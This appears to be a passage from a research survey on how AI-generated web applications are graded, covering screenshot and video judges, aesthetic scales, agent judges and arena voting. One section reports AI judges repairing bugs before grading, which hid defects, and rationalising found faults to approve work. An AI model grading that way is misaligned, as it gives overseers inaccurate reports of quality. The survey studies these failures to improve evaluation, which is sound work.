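A more detailed rubric doesn't let a judge rate what its evidence leaves out. *MM-WebAgent* (2026) splits appearance into layout, typography, colour, clarity and professionalism, and scores each from 0.2 to 1. The separate scores show where a page is weak, but the judge still works from an image, so it can't rate a window that opens only after a click.

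### Screenshots before, during and after an action

*ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge three screenshots of each result. The benchmark, from Tencent, has 1,825 tasks, including web pages, games, simulations and drawings. A program opens each result in a browser, performs a scripted interaction and takes a screenshot before, during and after it. The judge also receives the task, the code and a checklist of ten items written for that task. Five items mainly concern what is visible, such as layout and feedback to the user, and five concern the code. The judge scores each item out of 10.

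To validate the judge, several front-end engineers scored the work of six models on 280 tasks without seeing the judge's scores. The reference was the median of their ratings. Six models give 15 pairs per task, and the researchers counted how often the judge and the engineers agreed about which result in a pair was better:

| Judge | One screenshot | Three screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.1% | 71.3% |
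| o4-mini | 76.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1% | 91.0% |

The extra screenshots raised agreement by three to four percentage points for every judge, but the choice of judge mattered far more. Gemini also needed the code, and agreed with the engineers only 74.9% of the time when it had the screenshots alone. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement, so 91% is a strong result. But that figure includes pairs where one page is broken and the other is fine, and agreement is probably lower when both pages are good.

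Zhang and colleagues also compared the benchmark's ranking of models with that of WebDev Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous web applications. The similarity was 94.4%, against 69.4% for an earlier benchmark. The measure adds up how many places each model moves between the two rankings and scales the total so that identical rankings score 100%. If the scaling divides by the largest possible total, a random order would score about 33% rather than 0%, so 69.4% is weaker agreement than it seems. The 94.4% is still high, but it measures agreement on the ranking of models, not on the quality of individual pages.

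Three pictures can show that a click had an effect. On the village hall site, these could be a free slot, the booking window and then the slot marked as taken. They can't show whether the window stutters as it opens, and one short interaction can't reach every state. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sampling at fixed moments may miss faults in longer workflows or in the physics of a game.

### Judging from a recording

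Video can show faults that screenshots miss. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VideoVIBE*, recorded people using web applications that seven AI systems had built. In one application, clicking "Begin Reading" opens a window on top of existing text, so neither is legible, but the first screen looks normal. Annotators confirmed 6,338 faults in the recordings and sorted them into twelve groups. Across the seven systems, the two most common groups were poor motion and poor visual hierarchy, which concerns whether the important things on a page stand out. A screenshot of the first screen can show much of the poor hierarchy but none of the poor motion.

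The researchers turned some of the faults into about 1,700 multiple-choice questions, in which a model receives the recording and the page's code and picks the fault. In August 2026 the best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 64.5. A system of several cooperating agents built on the same model scored 71.7 by checking the first answer against the code and enlarged frames. The test is easier than real grading in one respect, because the question implies that something is wrong and lists the candidates, while a model grading a new village hall site has to notice without prompting that the booking window covers the calendar. But some of the candidate faults are hard to tell apart, and a grader may only need to detect that a fault exists. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also now an old and inexpensive model.

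As with exploration by a browser agent, the judge can rate only what somebody did during the recording.

### Is one scale for beauty defensible?

Many of the scales in use mix faults with taste. On the scale in *WebGen-Agent* (2025), 0 is a blank page and 1 has major rendering problems, which are plain faults. At the top, 5 requires a design that is "cutting-edge, beautiful, and memorable", and a page that is clean "but lacks modern flair" gets a 3. The village hall's members might be best served by a plain page with large type and a calendar that looks like the paper diary. On this scale it would lose two points for that. (*WebGen-R1* (2026) uses a similar prompt as a training reward, so a model trained on it would learn the same preference.)

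*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) uses pairwise comparisons instead of absolute scores because designers interpret scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. In the study, 194 experts, mostly designers, web developers and researchers, compared pairs of websites made by ten AI app-building tools and chose the one they would be more likely to deliver to a client. The researchers converted 4,075 of these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, which starts all competitors at the same rating and adjusts it after every result. In August 2025 the top tool, Orchids, won 67.5% of its comparisons and the bottom one, Replit, won 38.9%. The tools in the middle were too close to separate.

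Comparisons avoid the problem of interpreting a scale, but the ratings still average over people with different tastes. A site that half the experts love and half dislike ends up in the middle, along with a site that everyone finds acceptable. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research that found only moderate agreement about the beauty of interfaces, both among people in general and between experts and ordinary users. The hall's secretary might well choose differently from the panel. A comparison also can't establish that the winner is good, and the study included no sites by human designers for comparison.

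Sun and colleagues' results suggest that absolute scores may also stop working once models are good. They tested seven models with and without their design techniques on Cookie-Bench, where a model judge uses each site before scoring its aesthetics out of 100. Without the techniques, all seven models scored between 91 and 96. With them, Kimi K3's score fell from 94.6 to 93.0 and GLM-5.3's from 92.8 to 91.6. But in blind comparisons, people preferred the sites made with the techniques for every model, by margins of 12 to 34 percentage points. People may have been responding to the interaction as well as the looks, so this doesn't show that the judge's aesthetic scores were wrong. But when every model scores above 90, there is little room left on the scale to reflect even a clear preference.

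Grading the parts of appearance separately makes some of the grades easier to defend. *WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) computes some visual measures by rule, such as layout consistency and sparsity, and has a model judge the general visual experience. It separately checks whether the page has the look the user asked for. One user, for example, asked for a timer in tomato red and gave the exact colour code, so that requirement has a right answer. The weights for the overall score come from a survey at the researchers' industrial partner. The researchers discarded responses completed in two minutes or less, which left 141 of 899. These weights are better than guesses, but they reflect one group's priorities, and there is no reason to expect other groups, such as the members of a village hall, to share them.

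A single scale is reasonable for separating broken pages from sound ones, because people largely agree about overlapping text or a button that is off the screen. It is much harder to defend for choosing between two sound pages. For the village hall, a grader could turn the agreed part into yes-or-no criteria: no text overlaps, every button is visible on a phone, and the text stands out from its background. Contrast can be calculated from the two colours, and the international accessibility guidelines for websites set a minimum of 4.5 to 1 for normal-size text. The people who will use the site would then choose between a grid and a diary layout.

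## Can a model judge grade a whole codebase by reading and running it?

An agent judge is a model judge that gathers its own evidence. Given a copy of the builder's files and a command line, it can examine code that a screenshot doesn't show and that a browser agent reaches only through the screen. On the village hall site, for example, the server has to prevent overlapping bookings even when Anna and Ben press the button in the same second. An agent judge can test this by reading the booking code, starting the server and sending two booking requests at once. *AJ-Bench* (2026) traces the name "agent-as-a-judge" to a 2025 paper by Zhuge and colleagues.

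### A checklist, some tests and two scores

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team describes an agent judge for large builds. The judge receives the specification and the finished code, and then works in three stages:

1. It splits the specification into a checklist of requirements that it can verify.
2. It checks each requirement by inspecting the code and by writing and running its own tests.
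3. It reports two scores. The checklist rate is the share of requirements that pass. The overall score is the judge's rating of the build as a whole, and 8 or more counts as passing.

The checklist rate counts every requirement equally, so the overall score is meant to reflect that some matter more than others. But the judge has no written weights to follow, as it would with a rubric tree, so it may weigh the same requirement differently from one build to the next.

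### Testing the judge where an answer key exists

Builds like the village hall site have no reference test suite, so the judge's scores are hard to check. The Qwen team therefore tested the judge on builds that do have a suite, without giving it the tests, and then used it on builds that don't.

The tasks came from *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and several universities. Each of its 104 tasks is to recreate an open-source Python library from a requirements document, starting with an empty folder. The benchmark then runs the library's original tests on the result. A library is only used as a task if the original passes all of these tests.

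The Qwen team collected builds by six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and its own Qwen 3.6, and ran the hidden tests on each. For each task they kept up to four builds, chosen to make the test results as varied as possible. The judge scored the same builds, and the researchers compared its scores with the share of hidden tests passed. Besides rank correlation, they used two measures:

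- Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks in which the build that the judge scored highest was also the one that did best on the hidden tests. Guessing among four builds would give 25%.
- Regret is the amount lost by following the judge. If the best build passes 90% of the tests and the judge's favourite passes 70%, the regret is 0.20.

Choosing builds with varied results makes the judge's job easier, because several attempts by one good model would usually differ much less.

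### How the judges went wrong

The team first prompted the judge, Qwen-Plus, to verify each requirement by code review. They then revised the prompt five times, each time in response to a problem they had noticed.

The judge often read the code without running anything, and passed plausible but incorrect code. When it did write tests, they were often too few or too simple. Reading can miss even obvious violations. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), a model judge gave a perfect 10 to a program in which one service imported code from another, although an automated check had detected the import.

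Once the judge ran tests, it mostly tested single functions, so it could give a good score to a library that failed as soon as anyone tried to import it. On the village hall site, a function that compares two time ranges could pass every test even if the booking page never calls it. Anthropic described a real example in a March 2026 post about using agents to build applications. In a video game design tool that one agent made, characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the controls, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game.

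The judge also confused its role with the builder's. It sometimes repaired a bug before grading, which hid the defect, or ran the tests the builder had left in the project instead of writing its own. It also excused failures by arguing that the builder's different behaviour was acceptable. Anthropic saw something similar in its testing agent, which found real problems but then rationalised them and approved the work. An engineer there corrected this over several rounds of reading the agent's logs, finding verdicts he disagreed with and changing the prompt, until the grades seemed reasonable.

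Finally, the judge read large parts of the code when it needed only the entry points and the interfaces, which used up its limited working memory. After addressing this in the fourth revision, the team added long lists of forbidden commands and further rules of procedure. These are the results for each revision, with the overall score as the judge's verdict:

| Prompt | Problem it addresses | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | Kendall's tau |
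|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Reading without running | 57.9% | 0.086 | 0.379 |
| v2 | No end-to-end check | 63.9% | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| v3 | Repairing and excusing the build | 62.4% | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| v4 | Reading too much | 67.4% | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| v5 | More detailed rules | 59.6% | 0.098 | 0.471 |

Tau rose steadily up to v4, and the share of pairs the judge ordered correctly went from 69% to 74%, counting a tie as half right. But regret didn't improve. Although the v4 judge picked the best build more often than the v1 judge, its wrong picks scored about 27 percentage points lower than the best build on the hidden tests on average, compared with 20 for v1.

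The team concludes that moderately detailed rules help a judge and that too many overwhelm it. This is plausible, but the evidence that too many rules hurt is thin. Best-of-N accuracy fell by almost eight points from v4 to v5, while tau hardly changed, and accuracy is noisy with only about 100 tasks. When the team later compared judge models, Qwen 3.6 Plus, apparently the same judge as before, scored 62.6% with the same v4 prompt, down from 67.4%. That difference is half of the gain from v1 to v4.

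Although the team also credits v4 with the best filtering at thresholds of 8 and 9, it filtered best only at 8. At 9, the builds it let through were fourth best of the five. The team tuned the prompt and measured it on the same 104 tasks, so v4 would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

The biggest gap in these results is that they don't show how much running the code helps. The table starts with v1, which already addresses the failure to run tests, and the team gives no figures for the original prompt.

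### Asking the judge for proof

One way to stop a judge from guessing is to require evidence that a computer can check. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) does this for single programs. The judge gives a verdict and, if it thinks the program is wrong, writes a short script that produces an input that makes the program fail. Running the script shows whether the judge was right.

For the village hall, the judge could submit a sequence of requests that leaves two overlapping bookings in the database. If replaying the sequence on a fresh copy of the site produces the same result, the failure is real. Replaying protects builders from false failures and makes it harder for the judge to excuse a fault it has found, but it does little to prevent false passes. No single sequence of requests can prove that a site never accepts a double booking, so a judge can still pass the site without looking for one.

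### Is the overall score better than the checklist rate?

The Qwen team used the overall score as its main signal because, they write, it correlates consistently and much more strongly with the hidden tests than the checklist rate does. Their own figures for the five prompts don't support this. The table gives Spearman's rho and Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

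| Prompt | Pearson's r, overall score | Pearson's r, checklist rate | Spearman's rho, overall score | Spearman's rho, checklist rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 0.489 | **0.503** | 0.448 | **0.477** |
| v2 | 0.525 | **0.623** | 0.490 | **0.589** |
| v3 | 0.556 | **0.599** | 0.564 | **0.597** |
| v4 | **0.598** | 0.562 | **0.578** | 0.529 |
| v5 | **0.541** | 0.516 | **0.522** | 0.455 |

The checklist rate has a higher Pearson's r and Spearman's rho than the overall score under the first three prompts. It also has the highest value of each in the table, with an r of 0.623 under v2 and a rho of 0.597 under v3. The overall score leads only from v4 onwards. Under v4 it was ahead for all four judge models that the team compared, but by at most 0.05 in r and 0.07 in rho. Choosing v4 may have favoured the overall score, because the team calculated best-of-N accuracy and tau from that score and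 so preferred prompts under which it worked well.

The two scores are therefore about equally good on this evidence. The experiment can't test the main argument for the overall score, that it can give serious faults more weight, because the reference is the share of hidden tests passed, which counts every test equally. Suppose a village hall library had 200 tests, three of them about overlapping bookings. A version that failed only those three would pass 98.5%, so a judge that sensibly gave it 3 out of 10 would look badly wrong.

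### Which model judges best, and what a good score means

With the v4 prompt, the team compared four models in June 2026:

| Judge model | Best-of-N accuracy | Regret | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.4% | 0.052 | 0.579 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 67.3% | 0.054 | 0.553 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 62.6% | 0.080 | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% | 0.087 | 0.420 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was also the most stable judge. Qwen 3.7 Plus sometimes matched it in a single run, but its accuracy varied by about ten points either way across repeated runs. Changing the model mattered more than changing the prompt. Tau rose by 0.16 from DeepSeek V4 Pro to Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 0.09 from prompt v1 to v4. Several stronger models have come out since June, so the best judges would probably score higher now.

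A tau of 0.579 means the best judge put about one pair in five in the wrong order, even though the builds had been chosen to differ. High scores were also generous. The 139 builds to which Claude Opus 4.7 gave at least 8 passed only 61.5% of the hidden tests on average, and the 30 that received a 10, apparently the top mark, passed 72.1%. Some of those failures may be due to flawed tests, and one bad import can make many tests fail at once. Even so, a 10 from this judge is weak evidence that a library is ready to use.

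### What has to hold for the method to transfer

Using this judge on builds without a test suite assumes that it makes similar mistakes on them. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption for a request like the village hall's.

The specifications in *NL2Repo-Bench* average 18,800 tokens, or roughly 14,000 words. Annotators wrote them using a program that listed every class and function in the original library, and they had to describe everything the tests use. A senior engineer then studied the tests that agents failed, and the team corrected the documents where they were unclear. A judge can turn such a document into a fairly complete checklist. If it had only an eight-word request, it would have to think of double booking by itself, and models leave constraints of that kind out of their checklists more often than any other.

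Testing a library is also easier. The specification gives the exact name and arguments of each function, so the judge can call it directly. On a village hall site, the judge must first work out how to start the server, sign up two members and find the route that saves a booking. The library projects are public, so the judge may also have learned the original's correct behaviour in training, which it can't have done for a site that nobody has built before.

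The method also treats the hidden tests as ground truth, but tests can miss faults. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), the coding agent Codex examined 20,375 programs that had passed the official test suites for programming problems. It found and confirmed faults in 589 of them, or 2.9%, and five agents together found at least 906. If a judge catches a fault that the hidden tests miss, the method counts the correct verdict as an error. A program hard-coded for narrow cases can also pass the same tests as a sound one, which is why ICAE-Bench, by Peng and colleagues, includes an agent that reviews the code.

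The judge's own tests are another weak point. When Egashira and colleagues had agents write test suites from specifications, the suites missed almost half of the planted faults. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for unit tests, with those written by three agents catching between 72% and 82% of planted faults on average, compared with 63% for human-written tests of the same projects. The number of tests was a poor guide to how many faults they caught. Codex averaged 47 tests per project and caught more faults than the human-written tests, which averaged 263.

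The difference is probably because unit tests describe code that already exists and mostly works, while the code a judge grades may be wrong. If the judge reads a booking function that compares only start times and writes tests to match, the tests will pass and miss the bug. The judge has to take the expected result from the specification and use the code only to find out how to run the test.

Finally, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which uses bug fixes by 35 agents, reports that a judge's error depends on the version of the agent it grades. The Qwen team likewise warns that a judge calibrated on weak builders may be unable to tell good builds apart. Anyone relying on such a judge would need to repeat the test with builds from current models.

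### Dividing the work between text and vision

*AgencyBench*, from January 2026, splits the evidence among different graders instead of giving everything to one agent. Li and colleagues use fixed scripts where a result is objectively right or wrong, and model judges for the rest. For games and web pages, which make up 65 of the 138 tasks, the process has three parts:

1. A script opens the build in an isolated environment, clicks through a prepared sequence, and saves screenshots and recordings.
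2. A text judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scores the code against the task's rubric from 0 to 10. It must point to specific files or lines when it reports a failure.
3. A vision judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the screenshots and recordings from 0 to 10. It must treat any feature that it can't see in them as not demonstrated.

*AgencyBench* averages the scores of two ordinary model judges. Neither runs anything, so the prepared script determines what they can learn about the build's behaviour.

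One task asks for the board game Gomoku, in which two players take turns placing stones. The script places a stone on H8, another on H9, and then tries H9 again, which the game must refuse. To make this checkable, the task requires the builder to provide a function that returns the list of moves. If the script hadn't tried H9 twice, the vision judge would have had no picture of the refusal. The text judge might have found the rule in the code, but it couldn't have confirmed that the rule works without running the game.

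Li and colleagues compared the judges' scores with those of four experts on 50 tasks and reported a kappa of 0.93. That is very high, but kappa for scores from 0 to 10 depends on how the researchers count scores that are close but not equal.

A model judge that works from screenshots can miss evidence. In a separate comparison, *OpenComputer* (2026), agents carried out 120 tasks in desktop software. A model judge that could request more screenshots agreed with people on 95 tasks, while hard-coded checks of the software's state agreed on 113. Much of the evidence, such as earlier output in a terminal window, was never on the screen all at once. An agent judge with a command line can avoid this problem, for example by searching the village hall's bookings table for overlapping times.

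### What agent judging costs

Anthropic gives a breakdown for one long build, a music production program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in just under four hours. The whole run cost $124.70. A testing agent used the program in a browser three times, for $3.24, $3.09 and $4.06, and sent its findings back to the builder. That is about 8% of the total, and it uncovered serious gaps, including a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. (Claude can't hear, so the agent was less useful for judging the music.)

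About $3.50 per inspection is cheap for a single product, but the cost adds up in training. If a model made eight attempts at each of 1,000 such tasks, grading every attempt once would cost about $28,000, and a training run may go through its tasks several times.

One way to save money is to have an agent explore a project once and reuse what it learns. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent studies an existing project and writes a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria, for a given change. A different model then scores each attempt in a single call. The median cost of a rubric was under a dollar, and each rubric can be used for any number of attempts. But the scoring model never runs the attempts, which saves money but gives up the main advantage of an agent judge. The method also needs an existing project, which an application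 build doesn't have.

Anthropic found that the value of its testing agent depended on which model built the application. When Claude Opus 4.5 was the builder, the agent caught significant problems throughout the build. Claude Opus 4.6 could do more without help, and the agent was an unnecessary expense on tasks that model handled reliably. A developer who knows which tasks those are can skip the inspection, but a benchmark has to inspect every build to identify them.

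## What do crowd votes on generated apps measure?

The Qwen team could check its agent judge against hidden tests, but for most application builds the only reference is the opinions of people who have used them. The largest collections of these opinions come from arenas, websites where people see two anonymous builds for the same request and vote for the better one.

### Casting a vote

Arena, a company formerly called LMArena, opened WebDev Arena in December 2024. A visitor types a request, two models each build it, and both applications appear side by side, ready to use. The visitor votes for one, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals which models built them only after the vote.

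The builds were small, and each had to fit into a single file using the React framework. The developer Simon Willison remarked in *WebDev Arena* that the site was really a test of React, TypeScript and the styling library Tailwind. As with the pages of HTMLBench-400, the single-file limit left little chance to test a village hall site for double-booking.

Code Arena replaced it in November 2025, according to the news site InfoQ (2025). Models now work as agents that create and edit files over many steps. Arena wants voters to weigh functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, and taste in a single vote.

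Design Arena, a competitor that launched in July 2025, gets more votes from each request. Its *Methodology* describes a five-vote tournament in which four models build the same thing. The visitor compares two pairs, then the two winners, then the two losers, and finally settles second and third place. The investor-research firm Sacra reports that Design Arena's full-stack builds can use a database, so in principle a voter could catch a double booking.

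Neither company describes a minimum viewing time. A vote counts the same whether the voter tested the app for ten minutes or glanced at the first screen.

Ties made up 26% of WebDev Arena's votes. Most of these were "both bad" votes (18% of all votes), so only about 8% went to pairs the voter found equally acceptable. Arena traced many of the bad pairs to code that didn't compile or relied on missing libraries.

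### Turning votes into ratings

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, and model C wins 64 of 100 against A. C and B have never met. Arenas place all three on one scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength $s$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad R = 400 \log_{10} s$$

where $R$ is the rating on the leaderboard. To find the strengths, Design Arena starts with a guess and repeatedly applies an update of this kind:

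$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(s_i + s_j)}$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of votes that model $i$ has won and $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes between $i$ and $j$. The procedure stops when the strengths hardly change. For A and B alone, with both strengths starting at 1, A's strength becomes 64/50 = 1.28 and B's becomes 36/50 = 0.72. The ratio is 1.78, and 400 × log₁₀(1.78) ≈ 100, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. C is another 100 points above A, so its predicted chance of beating B is 76%.

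The prediction assumes that one number can describe a model's appeal. Arena found that Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked among the worst models for games but much higher for other kinds of requests, so its overall rating depended on how many people asked for games.

Scores also depend on how ties are counted. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an arena for several kinds of program, counts both ties and "both bad" votes as half a win for each side. If A wins 40 votes, B wins 20 and 40 are ties, A scores 60% and leads by 70 rating points. Without the ties, A would score 67% and lead by 120. The half-win rule also treats two excellent booking sites the same as two that don't start.

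Code Arena has grown quickly:

| Date | Votes | Models | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | 66,698 | 31 | 1518 |
| 12 February 2026 | 151,146 | 41 | 1567 |
| 5 June 2026 | 352,929 | 85 | 1567 |
| 19 June 2026 | 391,241 | 90 | 1654 |

The first row comes from LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025). Sacra puts the total at roughly 492,000 votes on 106 models by mid-2026. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 50 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. The equal top ratings in February and early June therefore don't show that models had stopped improving.

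On the 19 June leaderboard from Arena (2026), Claude Fable 5 led with a score of 1654. GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that cost about a tenth as much, scored 1593. The 61-point gap means Claude Fable 5 would win about 59% of votes between the two, counting a tie as half a win.

Since July 2026, Arena has given new models on its leaderboard a provisional score from a reward model, which it trained on past votes to predict new ones. The site labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once enough people have voted. The provisional scores will include any bias the reward model learned from the old votes.

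### What the confidence intervals leave out

Arena (2026) listed the top two models on 12 February at 1567 ± 17 and 1560 ± 15, and gave each a possible rank of first or second. Leaving the order open is sensible because a seven-point lead means winning 51% of the time. The first model had 1,625 votes. Another model had about ten times as many, 16,009, and its interval of ± 8 was roughly half as wide.

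Design Arena usually stops calling a rating preliminary after 200 comparisons. Even if those votes were independent and the opponent's strength were known exactly, the 95% interval would be about 48 points either way. The votes are not fully independent, because one person casts all five votes in a session, and all five compare the same four builds.

A 95% interval of this kind estimates how far the rating might move if similar people voted again under the same conditions. It doesn't account for changes in those conditions. WebDev Arena at first required models to return their code in a fixed data format. When Arena removed that requirement in an experiment, ratings rose by 13 to 89 points, depending on the model. With an 89-point rise, a model without the requirement would beat the same model with it 62% of the time.

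What users consider a good response also shifts over time, as Arena acknowledges. MiniMax M3 fell 23 points, from 1528 to 1505, in the two weeks before the 19 June leaderboard (Arena, 2026). The model was probably a new entry with few votes, so the drop may be ordinary noise, but an interval can't separate noise from a change in the voters.

Collecting more votes doesn't remove a bias that voters share. Suppose one booking site is plain but prevents double-booking, and another is polished but allows it. One voter in ten tries to book a taken slot and then always chooses the plain site. The rest judge by looks, and 60% of them choose the polished site. The plain site gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46% of the votes, which puts it 28 Elo points behind. With 200 votes that gap could be chance, but with 20,000 it would be statistically clear, and the worse booking site would rank higher. The plain site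 would win only if more than one voter in six tried to book a taken slot.

### Two experts look at 100 old votes

In 2024 the operators' own paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), reported that crowd votes on chatbot answers agreed well with expert ratings. Votes on applications hold up less well. For WebDevJudge, in October 2025, Li and colleagues took 100 pairs from WebDev Arena's published votes, got the applications running again and asked two experts to judge them. They then repeated the exercise on 50 pairs with a rubric tree for each request:

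| Who is compared | Agreement, ties counted | Agreement, ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Experts and original votes, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two experts, human-written rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |

With ties counted, the experts disagreed on 35 pairs. If the right-hand column leaves out every pair that either side called a tie, they chose opposite winners in at most six of those 35, and most of their disagreement was about whether a difference was large enough to matter.

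When both sides picked a winner, experts disagreed with the original voters almost a quarter of the time and with each other about one time in eleven. Chance agreement would be 50%, so kappa is about 0.55 between experts and voters and 0.83 between experts. The sample is small, so the 53% could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Some voters were probably careless in those cases, but the voters had also written the requests. The hall's secretary may want a calendar that looks like her paper diary without saying so, and two software engineers would have no way of knowing that. A mismatch between her vote and theirs is partly noise and partly information that the experts lack. One way to separate the two would be to show the same voters the same pair a week later. If the secretary chose the diary-like calendar again, her vote would reflect a stable preference.

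### Does a rubric reveal quality or align the annotators?

The rubric raised agreement between experts from 65% to 92% with ties counted, but only from 91.3% to 95.5% without them. Its main effect was apparently to settle when two sites count as equal. This makes labels more consistent, but the threshold for a tie is mostly a convention and gives little information about which site is better.

Annotators who agree can still both be wrong if the rubric omits something important. The similar results with model-written and human-written trees don't rule this out. Both kinds follow the same plan, with branches for the user's intention, static quality and dynamic behaviour. The model also saw examples before writing its trees, so both kinds could omit the same thing.

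A rubric can also improve a judgment by prompting people to check things they would have skipped. Given a leaf such as "refuses an overlapping booking", both experts will try one and agree because they find the same fault. Agreement on a leaf such as "has a modern visual style" instead reflects the rubric author's taste. To measure how much of the improvement comes from finding more faults, researchers could plant known faults in some sites and count how many of them annotators find with and without the rubric.

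Li and colleagues relabelled all their pairs with rubrics instead of keeping the crowd's votes. Choosing consistent labels is reasonable for a benchmark of model judges, but these labels record what two engineers concluded from a checklist rather than what the person who asked for the application preferred.

### Polish, first impressions and side-by-side viewing

Liu and colleagues collected 197 votes on pairs of applications in an internal copy of Code Arena at Tencent, and six more people reviewed and corrected every vote to remove careless ones. Even after this review, one recorded vote favored a polished-looking application that crashed on its main function over a plainer one that worked.

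One case doesn't show how common this is. Across the 6,273 applications in their main experiment, automated scores for appearance and usability had a correlation of only 0.36, so looks are a poor guide to function in a single build. The correlation rose to 0.85 when they averaged each model's scores over all its applications. Crowd votes can therefore put models in roughly the right order even if many voters mostly judge appearance, because models that make attractive sites usually make usable ones too. A single vote on one village hall site doesn't benefit from this averaging.

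The format of the comparison also affects the result. Ortiz, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt to Product*, had 205 recruited people try applications made by three app-building services. Participants used each application alone and rated it, then saw two for the same request side by side and compared them. The study excluded people who rushed:

| Service | Ease of use, rated alone (1 to 5) | Comparisons won on ease of use | Comparisons won on visual appeal |
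|---|---|---|---|
| Firebase Studio | 3.68 | 42.5% | 45.5% |
| Bolt | 3.81 | 31.7% | 36.8% |
| Replit | 3.85 | 26.0% | 28.9% |

Side-by-side comparisons reversed the order of the isolated ratings on ease of use, which makes Ortiz and colleagues' conclusion that side-by-side comparison is the only reliable method less convincing. They based that conclusion on how little the isolated ratings differed. The differences in the first column are small, and only the one between Firebase Studio and Bolt was statistically significant, so part of the reversal may be due to chance. People who see two pages together may also form one general preference, largely from how the pages look, and apply it to every question. That would fit with Firebase Studio also winning on trust and on whether the design suited the task.

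The comparisons also excluded every pair in which an application failed to appear. This makes sense for studying preferences, but it leaves out a serious fault, since participants reported that only about two thirds of each service's applications appeared.

Other researchers control the viewing more tightly. Jung and colleagues required their experts to view both websites in full, randomised which one was on the left and allowed no ties. Zhuo and colleagues wait until both programs have finished before showing either, so that a faster model doesn't gain an advantage. Code Arena instead shows the application while the model is still building it. Arena stores each model's response time with the vote, so it could measure whether faster models win more votes. It also says it runs "bias audits" on changes to the site and corrects for their effect on voting before it updates the leaderboard.

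### Whose requests, and whose votes?

On WebDev Arena, many people clicked a sample request on the home page instead of writing their own. When Arena removed duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the order of the models barely changed. This suggests that the repetition did little harm to the ranking. Still, 40% of the votes added little variety.

The requests people write are short. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, the median request was 105 characters, and 63% of requests were not fully specified. Entertainment was the largest category, with 106 of the 369 requests. When someone briefly asks for a game, a voter can reward whichever result is more fun, which is a fair way to judge a game. Such a vote is a weaker test of whether a model can follow a page of rules about who may cancel which booking.

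The voters choose themselves. Arena's *FAQ* lists AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and invites people to vote as often as they like, so someone who votes 200 times has 200 times the influence of someone who votes once. Zhuo and colleagues advertised their arena in open-source communities and collected about 14,000 conversations over five months from more than 500 internet addresses, with 15 volunteer experts among the contributors. Design Arena had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, by Sacra's count, but a large crowd isn't necessarily representative. Few voters will ever have to use the sites they judge, while the hall's members would use theirs every week.

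LMArena's published rating code includes a partial remedy called style control. It adds measurable features of the two outputs to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the ratings exclude the average effect of those features. Using this method for generated apps would require a measure of polish and a decision about how much polish to discount, since people can reasonably prefer a good-looking site.

### Which variants reach the leaderboard

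*The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025) criticised Chatbot Arena, the same operator's leaderboard for text, because a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. The paper identified 27 variants that Meta had tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

Publishing only the best score among several variants inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each of 27 identical variants has an interval of ± 17 points, as the leading model did on Code Arena in February 2026. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 17 points above the true value by luck, which is more than twice the gap between first and second place on that leaderboard. The published interval wouldn't include this effect, because it is calculated from one model's votes and not the 26 unpublished scores.

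Arena replies that companies test many variations privately anyway, and that its site opens this testing to everyone. Early models appear under code names. If the company decides to release a model and the model meets Arena's policy, its score goes on the public leaderboard under its official name. This is a fair defence of testing before release, but the company still chooses the variant, which is what the criticism was about.

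This does less harm if the released model goes on to collect ten times as many votes, because the lucky 17 points then shrink to about two. The model keeps the advantage of being the variant that the crowd really likes best. That part of the rating is accurate, but it rewards companies for tuning their models to the arena's voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that even limited extra arena data brought relative gains of up to 112% in one experiment, on a test drawn from the same kind of requests.

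Counting only votes cast after a model's release would remove the luck with little downside. Publishing the number of variants each company tested would let readers judge the rest. One reason to want both is that Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, and Design Arena earns most of its money from AI developers. Arena (2026) announced in October that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

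## How closely do automated graders agree with people?

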